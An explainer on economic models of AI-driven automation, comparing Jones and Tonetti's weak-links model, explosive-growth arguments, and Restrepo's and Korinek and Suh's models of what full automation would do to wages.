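If the economy performs one unit of each of two tasks, output is 1. If machines then perform ten times as much of the first task, output rises to 1.82. As they perform ever more of it, output approaches 2, but it can't go higher unless the economy also performs more of the second task.

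The same reasoning gives the effect of making machines infinitely productive at any group of tasks. If the group accounts for a share $s$ of total costs, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of the US economy, and to cognitive work. Labor earns about two-thirds of national income, and they assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, which gives cognitive work a one-third share of national income. They also consider machines that do 95% of all tasks.

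| Elasticity of substitution | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (one third) | 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20 times |
| 0.61 | +3.2% | +89% | 108 times |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

*Effect on total output of making machines infinitely productive at each group of tasks.*

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger, about as much as nine years of growth at 2%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating 99% of tasks multiplies output by 7.2, twice as much as automating 95%, and automating the last 1% removes the limit on output.

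The formula understates these gains because it leaves the people who did the automated tasks idle. Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and machines each earn a third of national income, and all the cognitive workers move into the other human jobs and do them equally well. That doubles the supply of labor in those jobs. With an elasticity of 0.3, output then rises by 48% instead of 19%, even if nobody builds another machine. A software engineer would need time to become an electrician, so the early gain would probably lie between 19% and 48%.

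#### How easily can one task replace another?

In the table, automating 95% of tasks makes the economy 3.6 times as large if the elasticity is 0.3, and 108 times as large if it is 0.61. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, uses 0.61 as its baseline. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor across the whole economy.

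Jones and Tonetti think estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are too high to use for the elasticity between tasks, so they treat them as an upper limit. When machines get cheaper, firms use them more in tasks they already do and also give them new tasks. The capital-labor estimates include both responses, while the elasticity between tasks should include only the first. One review of many studies put the average capital-labor estimate at 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7.

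This is a good reason to choose a number below the usual estimates, but it doesn't show how far below. Autor and Kausik's estimate for capital and labor, 0.92, would allow almost any value under one. Jones has used different numbers, including 0.5 in the scenarios for 2030 that he co-wrote.

Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is below one. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as a chip in the 1970s, and firms use computers for almost everything. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. The share of private business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. But earlier computers could do only some kinds of tasks, so their record may understate how widely AI could replace other inputs.

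### How much of past growth came from automation?

At the moment a firm automates a task, it gains almost nothing. It switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the cost before and after is about the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti express this as

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

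Improvement here means getting better at a given task. The baseline combines people's improvement with everything else that affects productivity, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources. In the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year, and an average of 35% of income went to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That gap contributed about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than total productivity growth, so the baseline was about −0.1%.

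Jones and Tonetti find the baseline by estimating how much of the growth in output per worker came from people concentrating on fewer tasks. Output per worker, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year, and machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. When the same number of people do fewer tasks, more labor goes into each, and at an elasticity of 0.3 this adds 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points, to annual growth. That leaves almost none of the growth to be explained by people getting better at their tasks. The calculation already excludes gains from education, and they doubt that a graduate without a computer writes essays or inverts matrices much better now than in 1950.

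Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in all six sectors they studied. The gap was 3.2 points in farming and 9.5 in computer manufacturing. These are minimum estimates if the tasks that firms automate use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find easy what people find hard.

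They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at their existing ones. Those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Better machines therefore raised productivity mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them.

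#### Asking ChatGPT what firms had automated

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, they asked the tool to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals since 1950. The average estimate for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

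These are an AI model's impressions of history, and the headline results depend heavily on them:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people (points a year) | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 (baseline) | 3.6 | 87% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Elasticity of 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | Not reported |

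*Minimum estimates for the private business sector. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.*

Automation still accounts for more than half of growth when the elasticity changes, but halving the automation rate almost eliminates the gap between machines and people, and nearly all growth comes from the baseline. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. In March they still planned to repeat the exercise many times to measure its uncertainty.

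The instructions to ChatGPT could also make the automation rate look higher than it was. For car making, the list included only tasks that factories performed both in 1950 and today, which leaves out work invented since then. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task, just as a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till soil. But people took on many of the new tasks of the past century. If those tasks partly made up for the ones that machines took over, the share of work left to people fell more slowly than ChatGPT's figures suggest. The last row of the table may then be closer to the truth than it looks.

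### Simulating the rest of the century

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, funded by a fixed share of output. Research produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little, so firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. Automation therefore speeds up over time, though weak links hold the process back.

They simulate three assumptions about the last tasks. The results below come from a version in which machines keep improving at their historical pace:

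| What happens to the last tasks | Machines' share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| People's share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36% | Rises slowly toward 19% a year |
| People always do 3% | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

In the last row, machines do 97% of the tasks but earn nothing, because they do them so cheaply that buyers spend almost all their money on the 3% that still needs people. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

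If automation continues at its historical pace, these three economies look the same for the next 75 years, so growth figures from that period would not show which future is coming. In all three, income per person in 2060 is only about 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The cases differ only in the last few tasks, which the economy takes a long time to reach. ChatGPT's figures put people's share of tasks at 19% in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks every year, people would still have about 5% in 2098, more than the 3% they keep in one of the cases.

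In the faster version of the model, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy could reach infinite income, so the result means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

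The estimated gain in income by 2060 in the slower version was 19% in January's draft, 13% in March's, and 15% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk Jones gave in May (Jones 2026). In the same talk, growth in the faster version reached 13% by 2040. These revisions have not changed the main finding that the slower version takes most of a century to reach what the faster version reaches in a few decades.

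#### How close is the slower version to an explosion?

Whether growth eventually explodes in the middle case, where people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to automation and back to ideas. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, and settles at a steady rate if it is below one and the population grows steadily. They estimate it from current data as roughly

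$$\Phi \approx \frac{\text{improvement of people}+\dfrac{\text{automation rate}}{1-\sigma}}{\text{growth of output}}$$

The slower version has people improving by 0.5% a year, an automation rate of 1.7% and output growth of 3%, so Φ is about 0.98. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the slower version | Φ |
|---|---|
| Automation half as fast | 0.6 |
| No change | 0.98 |
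| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Elasticity of 0.61, as in GATE | 1.6 |
| Automation at 4% a year, as in computer manufacturing | 2.1 |

Jones and Tonetti's full calculation puts Φ at 0.95 for the slower version and 2.06 for the faster one. The slower version is just below the threshold but was above it in the January draft, so its long-run outcome depends on small differences in numbers that nobody knows well.

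The prediction of slow change over the next few decades is more robust. Even with Φ at about two, growth takes roughly 40 years to explode in the faster version, because each weak link limits output until machines take it over. But this holds only if automation starts at a pace some industry has already experienced. Jones and Tonetti did not simulate a sudden jump in what machines can do.

### The case for explosive growth

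A richer economy can build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If machines could do every task, that limit would disappear, and growth would depend on how fast machines could make more machines:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

In a fully automated economy, better technology permanently raises the rate of growth because production isn't limited by the supply of workers. Suppose such an economy invests 20% of its output, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. Growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. If better technology doubles the output of each dollar of capital, growth rises to 11%, and another doubling raises it to 27%. In today's economy, better machines raise the level of output, but a shortage of workers soon limits further gains.

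Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of this kind and find that full automation of production alone would have a dramatic effect on growth. If AI also automates research, the output of each dollar of capital keeps rising, and so does the growth rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, centers on the prospect of AI automating both production and research. Jones and Tonetti's own model behaves the same way once machines do everything. The two camps mostly agree on what full automation would do to growth but disagree about when, or whether, it will happen.

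Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) bases its estimate of the timing of automation on the technology, linking investment in computing and better algorithms to the share of tasks that AI can do, and then to output. Jones and Tonetti instead start from the pace of automation since 1950. A model like GATE can therefore produce much faster automation than any in the historical record, but it depends on an assumption about how much compute and algorithmic progress each further task requires, which nobody can check for tasks that AI can't yet do.

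#### Can research take off before everything else?

Growth might accelerate well before machines do every task if AI automates the research that improves AI. In the simplest version, better algorithms allow the same computers to run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how economists use past data to judge whether this loop would speed up or fade. Suppose research effort on algorithms grew by 20% a year and their quality by 30%, so that each 1% of extra effort produced about 1.5% of extra quality. If AI researchers then did the work, effort would grow in step with quality, and each round of improvement would be larger than the last. If quality had grown by only 10% a year, each round would be smaller than the last and the loop would fade.

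A thousand researchers can't do in a day what one does in a thousand days, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI argues that this could delay an explosion. Research steps that are hard to improve can also limit AI's effect on the whole process, according to work by the economist Benjamin Jones cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. It is not yet clear how serious this limit would be, because estimates of how easily computing power can replace human researchers range from not at all to quite easily, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

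In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. Better software can speed up research on hardware, for example, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough.

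Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the scenarios for 2030, in which AI research plays almost no role. In the most extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and annual growth reaches 15%. Yet the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger. Almost all the extra output comes from using AI to produce goods and services.

The two papers differ so much because they model AI's effect on research differently. In the scenarios, research receives a fixed share of GDP. If AI makes GDP 5% larger, research gets 5% more resources, and productivity growth from new ideas rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and say their estimate is probably too low. Davidson and colleagues include more of that feedback but start with software research that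 needs no people. AI research doesn't seem to have reached that point, since people still supply most of the important ideas, so the six years would not have started yet.

### Which assumptions produce the disagreement?

Coey (2026) responds to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, arguing that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little specific to AI. He accepts the model as an account of past growth but suggests several changes to it for describing future growth.

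One objection concerns the direction of research. In the model, every new idea improves machines at all tasks in proportion, but Coey points out that inventors have a strong incentive to work on bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest. That incentive existed before AI. Builders and hospitals have long wanted machines to do their most labor-intensive work, and the historical automation rate already includes the results of efforts to build them. The objection matters if AI makes it easier to aim research at a chosen problem, which seems plausible but has little evidence so far.

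He also doubts that the parameters of the research process will stay the same. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and they set the parameter for how quickly this happens at −2, based on past data. AI could raise this parameter by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If it rose to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the slower version would go from 0.95 to about 1.4, well within the range that produces explosive growth. Both a change of that size and the assumption of no change at all are speculative.

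He also proposes adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment. This would change the model less than it appears to, because machines in it can already replace people completely at any task where they are cheaper. A digital worker is therefore a machine that is good at more tasks, and which tasks it can do is still an open question.

Coey's more fundamental suggestion concerns joint production, in which people and machines do a task together. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task. If AI helps people with the bottleneck tasks, their productivity at those tasks could grow much faster than 0.5% a year. In the case where people keep 3% of tasks forever, long-run growth equals the growth rate of that productivity. If AI made nurses and electricians 3% more productive every year, growth would settle at 3% instead of 0.5%, and the economy would still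 need them.

In a July 2026 post, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster version of the model, and attributes almost all of the difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and also notes that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of tasks.

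The criticism of the data is fair. The date for capable robots is much harder to defend, because humanoid robots' first paid jobs were narrow and factories would need years to build enough robots. But Bayesian Investor is right that the dispute is about when capable robots will arrive. The same equations can give very different growth rates depending on whether that happens in 2030 or 2060.

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. That is true for labor demand, but the elasticity still matters for growth because machines need energy, land and raw materials. If the economy can't easily do without these inputs, it will grow slowly even when machines do all the work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that AI can't create more land, and that slow changes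 in organizations and politics could also limit growth.

Slow growth would not prove that the economy still needed people, because a shortage of something else, such as electricity, can hold back even a factory with no staff. Replacing the last workers might not cause a burst of growth either, because firms switch to a machine as soon as it costs slightly less than a person. Firms could automate the remaining human tasks one by one, with little extra output at each step, and the economy could grow quickly only later, as the machines improved.

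## What would happen to wages if machines could do all work?

Rapid growth would not guarantee rising wages. Wages have mostly followed output over the past two centuries because production required people as well as machines. Several economists have modeled an economy in which machines can do all the work without people. In these models, people can usually still find paid work, but they earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job, however large the economy becomes. Economists disagree about whether that would be more or less than people earn today.

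### Restrepo's two premises

The simplest of these models comes from one of the two economists behind the task model. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two premises:

1. Developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this model means that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can do it.
2. The economy's stock of compute keeps growing without limit.

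In Restrepo's model, AGI makes it possible to automate all work, but doing so isn't always worthwhile because compute used for one task is unavailable for others. Compute here includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work. Restrepo also assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, though some customers may not accept the substitute.

People and machines can both contribute to any task. The amount of task $i$ that gets done is

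$$X_i = L_i + \frac{Q_i}{\kappa_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of workers on the task, $Q_i$ is the compute devoted to it, and $\kappa_i$ is the compute that can replace one worker. If $\kappa_i$ is 4, then 40 units of compute do the work of ten people.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. He suggests that producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are bottlenecks. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, and its price never rises beyond a certain level. His possible examples are crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

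In the formula that Jones and Tonetti use, all work is a bottleneck in this sense as long as the elasticity of substitution is finite, even if it is above one. The price of any task in fixed supply keeps rising as the rest of the economy grows, whether or not the task is a weak link, meaning one whose scarcity limits total output.

Machines eventually take over part of every bottleneck. Suppose only people repair power lines while machines do everything else. As compute grows, everything except repairs becomes more plentiful, so the price of a repair rises until it exceeds the value of the compute needed to do it. Owners of compute can then gain by switching some of it to repairs. People may keep doing supplementary work, which isn't a bottleneck, because its price might never get that high.

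### From a product to a sum

An example with two tasks shows how this affects wages. Let output be $Y=\sqrt{X_1X_2}$, where $X_1$ is design and $X_2$ is repairs. One unit of compute can replace a designer, and four units can replace a repairer. There are more units of compute than workers.

While only people can do repairs, machines do all the design and everyone works on repairs, so

$$Y=\sqrt{QL}$$

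Output depends on the product of compute, $Q$, and labor, $L$. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{Q/L}$, so more compute raises wages.

Once machines can do repairs too, a worker who does them frees four units of compute for other uses. The economy in effect has $Q+4L$ units of compute, and it does best to spend half on each task:

$$Y=\sqrt{\frac{Q+4L}{2}\times\frac{Q+4L}{8}}=\frac{Q+4L}{4}$$

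Compute and labor now add instead of multiplying, as in Autor's phase transition. An extra worker adds exactly one unit of output, no matter how much compute there is.

| Compute per worker | Output per worker, only people repair | Wage | Output per worker, machines can repair | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 26 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 16 | 251 | 1 | 0.4% |

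*The labor share is always 50% while only people can do repairs.*

The wage stops at 1 because four units of compute, worth 0.25 each, can do a repairer's job, and no employer would pay a repairer more than that compute costs. When compute can do every task, doubling it doubles the output of everything. Each unit therefore stays as productive as before, so even a very large supply of compute doesn't make compute or workers worthless.

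Restrepo proves that the same thing happens in any economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output. People with a given skill end up earning the value of the compute they save in the task that is hardest for machines. People doing supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate the work. Supplementary work could therefore provide familiar jobs for a long time, but not steadily rising pay.

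#### Cheaper AI and better technology

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Wages that depend on the cost of replacing a worker might seem bound to fall just as fast. In the example, though, the wage depends on how much harder repairs are for machines than design is:

$$\text{wage}=\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_{\text{repair}}}{\kappa_{\text{design}}}}$$

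If machines become twice as efficient at both tasks, the wage doesn't change, because a repairer saves half as much compute but each unit is worth twice as much. If machines become twice as efficient only at repairs, the wage falls from 1 to 0.71. Epoch AI's estimate of how fast costs fall comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. If costs fell that fast for office work but not for physical work, people who could do only office work would lose, and electricians might gain.

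Wages could also keep rising if technology improved. Restrepo extends the model to let AI do research, which makes all production more efficient. In his equations, wages then grow at the rate of technological progress. If compute grew by 20% a year and technology by 5%, output would grow by about 25% and wages by about 5%, and labor's share of income would still fall toward zero. This holds only if new ideas help people at their work as much as they help machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas mostly help machines, in which case wages would grow much more slowly.

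### Would workers as a group be better off?

Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before machines competed with workers. If they did, a small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce could move to a "no-AGI zone" and work the way people used to. With constant returns to scale, 1% of workers would produce 1% of the old total output. The rest of the economy would lose only what it had been paying them, which is less, so the move would raise total output. That is impossible in a competitive economy, which already makes output as large as possible.

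In the example, a worker without machines would split the day between design and repairs and produce 0.5, half of what the same worker earns in the AGI economy.

The proof's guarantee is limited because it compares an AGI economy with one that has no compute, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from partial to full automation. The table supports their doubt, because with 100 units of compute per worker, the wage drops from 5 to 1 when machines learn to do repairs, and the proof guarantees only 0.5. Workers can't return to a wage of 5 by setting up a zone, because they would need 100 units of compute each, and those units now produce more elsewhere. The guarantee also covers only the total, so people with some skills could lose while others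 gained.

Land, energy and minerals are a more serious problem. People in a no-AGI zone would need land to live on and fuel for their workshops, and they would have to outbid buyers in the AGI economy for both. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in this case. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. But wages alone could still fall, leaving people who own no land worse off.

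#### When a falling labor share goes with rising wages

Workers in the United States seem to have gained from past falls in the labor share. Autor and Kausik estimate that wages rose 2.4% for each 1% fall, which implies that output per worker rose by about 3.4%. In the other eleven countries they studied, the labor share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

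In Restrepo's final economy, output per worker rises by only about 1% for each 1% fall in the labor share, so wages stay the same. The extra growth that made automation good for American wages no longer occurs. Autor and Kausik's estimates can't show when that growth would stop, because their statistical method assumes that labor and capital are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity close to one. Their US estimate is more reliable than those for other countries because it uses 66 years of data, compared with at most 27 for the others.

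### A smooth path and a jagged one

Wages could take very different paths to the same final level. Restrepo considers two extreme cases, one where compute is the constraint and one where algorithms are.

In the first case, developers know how to automate a task well before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute. When machines start doing a task, the wages of people with that skill fall for a while as workers move to their remaining tasks, and then rise again. Firms automate the last task only once the wage has risen to the cost of replacing the worker, so the wage doesn't drop suddenly. Total wages rise throughout. In the example, the wage climbs to 1 as compute reaches four units per worker, then stays there.

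In the second case, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone finds out how. Workers whose tasks have not yet been automated can earn far more than their eventual wage, because only they can do work that everything else depends on. Once machines can do the last task that uses their skill, that premium disappears at once, which is the drop from 5 to 1 in the table. Output per worker jumps from 10 to 26 at the same moment, so the same automation could cause both an economic boom and a collapse in pay.

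The second path is more dangerous for anyone choosing a career, because a repairer's pay would be highest just before it fell, and nothing in wages beforehand would show that the fall was coming.

Office work currently looks closer to the second path. OpenAI estimated that models did office tasks about 100 times more cheaply than experts. Even if that estimate leaves out the cost of checking the work, it suggests that compute is not what keeps people in those jobs. Some other work looks closer to the first path. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They expect compute to limit automation in some tasks and capability to limit it in others.

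They also warned that some abilities might need vastly more compute than developers could afford. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, which tests the ability to apply unfamiliar rules. In 2025, the best AI scored 16% on it, while humans averaged 62%. AI models have since passed the human average, so this example no longer supports their warning, though the warning may still apply to other tasks.

### How soon could machine compute exceed human compute?

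In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income can't exceed people's share of all compute, if each person counts as the compute needed to replace them:

labor share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

A rough calculation with his figures shows how fast that limit could fall. Estimates of the computing power of a human brain range from $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second, so eight billion people amount to between $8\times10^{25}$ and $8\times10^{27}$. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's machines at $10^{21}$. People are therefore ahead by a factor of between 80,000 and 8 million. If machine compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would catch up after

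$$\frac{\ln 80{,}000}{\ln 2.5}\approx 12\text{ years}$$

on the low estimate, and after about 17 years on the high one.

Restrepo's figure for machine computing power is out of date. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You 2026) puts the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, according to the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. The total is $2\times10^{22}$ operations a second, twenty times Restrepo's figure, which shortens the wait to between 9 and 14 years, or until 2035 to 2040.

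The growth rate is just as uncertain. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It estimates that the total stock, as opposed to sales, tripled in 2025. Growth could also slow sharply. Thompson and colleagues note that annual gains in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, and without such gains twice the compute costs twice as much. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, catching up would take 20 to 32 years.

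All these dates are only illustrative, because a brain's operation count may be a poor guide to the compute needed to replace a worker. Starting from chip memory instead gives a much shorter wait. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 million to 171 million agents based on leading models. If each could do one person's work around the clock, they would match 140 million to 720 million people on a 40-hour week, or about 4% to 20% of the world's workforce. With 2.5-fold growth a year, they would match the whole workforce two to four years later. This calculation is also hypothetical, because current agents can't do most people's jobs.

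Wages would not change abruptly when machines' total capacity for work matched that of humans, and labor could still earn up to half of all income. If machine capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, that limit would fall to about 0.01%.

### Do human tasks have an upper limit?

Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do everything. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* compares economies where this is true with economies where it isn't. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they measure by the compute a machine would need. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks.

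If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh suggest that such a limit may exist because the brain has finite computing power. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever as long as machines don't automate the others too quickly.

New jobs don't change this result, because in the model every new job is a new combination of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of deciding what output is wanted, writing a prompt, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. Machines that could do all the old tasks could therefore do any new job too. This assumption is questionable because combining the tasks may be the hard part, as AI's low scores on whole freelance projects suggest.

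Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Case | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

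Wages in both AGI cases collapse before machines can do everything. In one example, an economy has a fixed stock of capital ten times as large as its workforce, and tasks are very poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Automation raises wages at first because it lets people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. The wage peaks when machines can do about 83% of tasks. By the time they can do 91%, it has fallen by about 85% from that peak.

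Once machines can do enough tasks, there are too many people for the work that only people can do. Some of them go back to tasks that machines also do, and the pay for those tasks sets everyone's wage. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, machines' work is abundant enough to make everything else very cheap, so people who do the last few tasks could earn nearly all of the economy's income.

#### The race between automation and investment

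Investment can keep wages from collapsing by providing more machines for people to work with. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, long-run wages grow at twice that rate, so faster automation is better for workers. Above 9%, investment can't keep up with automation. If machines take over 12% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 12% a year while output grows by 18%. If they take over more than 18%, wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical rate is about 1.7%, well within the range where faster automation helps workers.

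Wages would rise with automation right up to the turning point, so decades of rising wages would be poor evidence that they would not fall in the next decade. Faster automation would make wages rise more quickly but also fall sooner. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* says in its revised abstract that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

The size of the collapse is less reliable than its direction. With these parameters, wages end up at a little over a third of their starting level. This result assumes that one unit of capital does exactly as much of an automated task as one worker, and a different assumption could put the final wage above today's. The four simulations also leave out other kinds of technological progress. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up innovation, the returns to labor and capital both rise.

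The average could also hide large differences. If people have different skills, a shrinking group of workers whose tasks are hard to automate earns more and more, while most of the workforce loses.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Many economists answer fears about AI with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. A person who is worse than a machine at every task is still at less of a disadvantage in some tasks than in others, so it can be worthwhile for that person to specialize in those. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Smith (2024) applied this principle to a future in which AI outperforms people at every task.

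Suppose the compute for a one-hour medical appointment would produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor would produce only $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it for medicine would be a waste, so the human doctor would still see the patient. Smith argues that the true cost of using AI is the value of whatever else it could have done. In his view, making AI more plentiful doesn't remove this cost, because a richer society has more demand for AI's best uses.

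The argument is right about jobs. In the design and repair example, people keep working and specialize in repairs because repairs are relatively hard for machines. They also earn twice what they could without machines.

The argument is much weaker as a case for rising wages. Smith suggests that people in a very rich society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But the price depends on the cheapest alternative as well as what customers can afford. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that another hour with an AI doctor adds only $500 in engineering costs. If five hours with a human doctor are as good as one with the AI, the human can charge at most $100 an hour. If no number of human appointments can match one with the AI, there may be no fee at which patients would choose the human.

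Restrepo responds to the comparative advantage argument by saying that machines would not specialize. If they did only engineering while people did all the medicine, engineering would keep growing and medicine would not, and an economy that needs both would become badly unbalanced. He adds that Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialize. When a large country trades with a small one, the large one can produce both goods and set their prices, and machines would be in the large country's position in an AGI economy.

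Smith's position is closer to this than his title suggests. He notes that wages in Korinek and Suh's model collapse partially, but by a large amount. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain, and that it depended on constraints that affect AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips. Shortages of energy and land would affect people too, and he now favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much of either.

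Such laws would address the weak point in Restrepo's no-AGI zone, since people would no longer have to compete with machines for the resources needed to live. The laws would not raise wages above the cost of replacing a worker. Slowing automation could keep wages higher for longer, but Korinek and Suh find that the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

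Comparative advantage places no lower limit on wages. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) points out that the principle shows only that people gain from trading with machines, and that the gain could be too small to buy food.

Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of labor. In the short run, AI workers might multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways that make workers productive. The world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge undertaking. Each worker, human or artificial, would then have less equipment and produce less, so wages would fall. With constant returns to scale, wages would return to their old level once there was as much equipment per worker as before.

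Investment can't create more land, so a shortage of land could lower wages permanently. Korinek and Suh modify their business-as-usual case by adding a fixed resource that earns 10% of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity value after about 25, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do.

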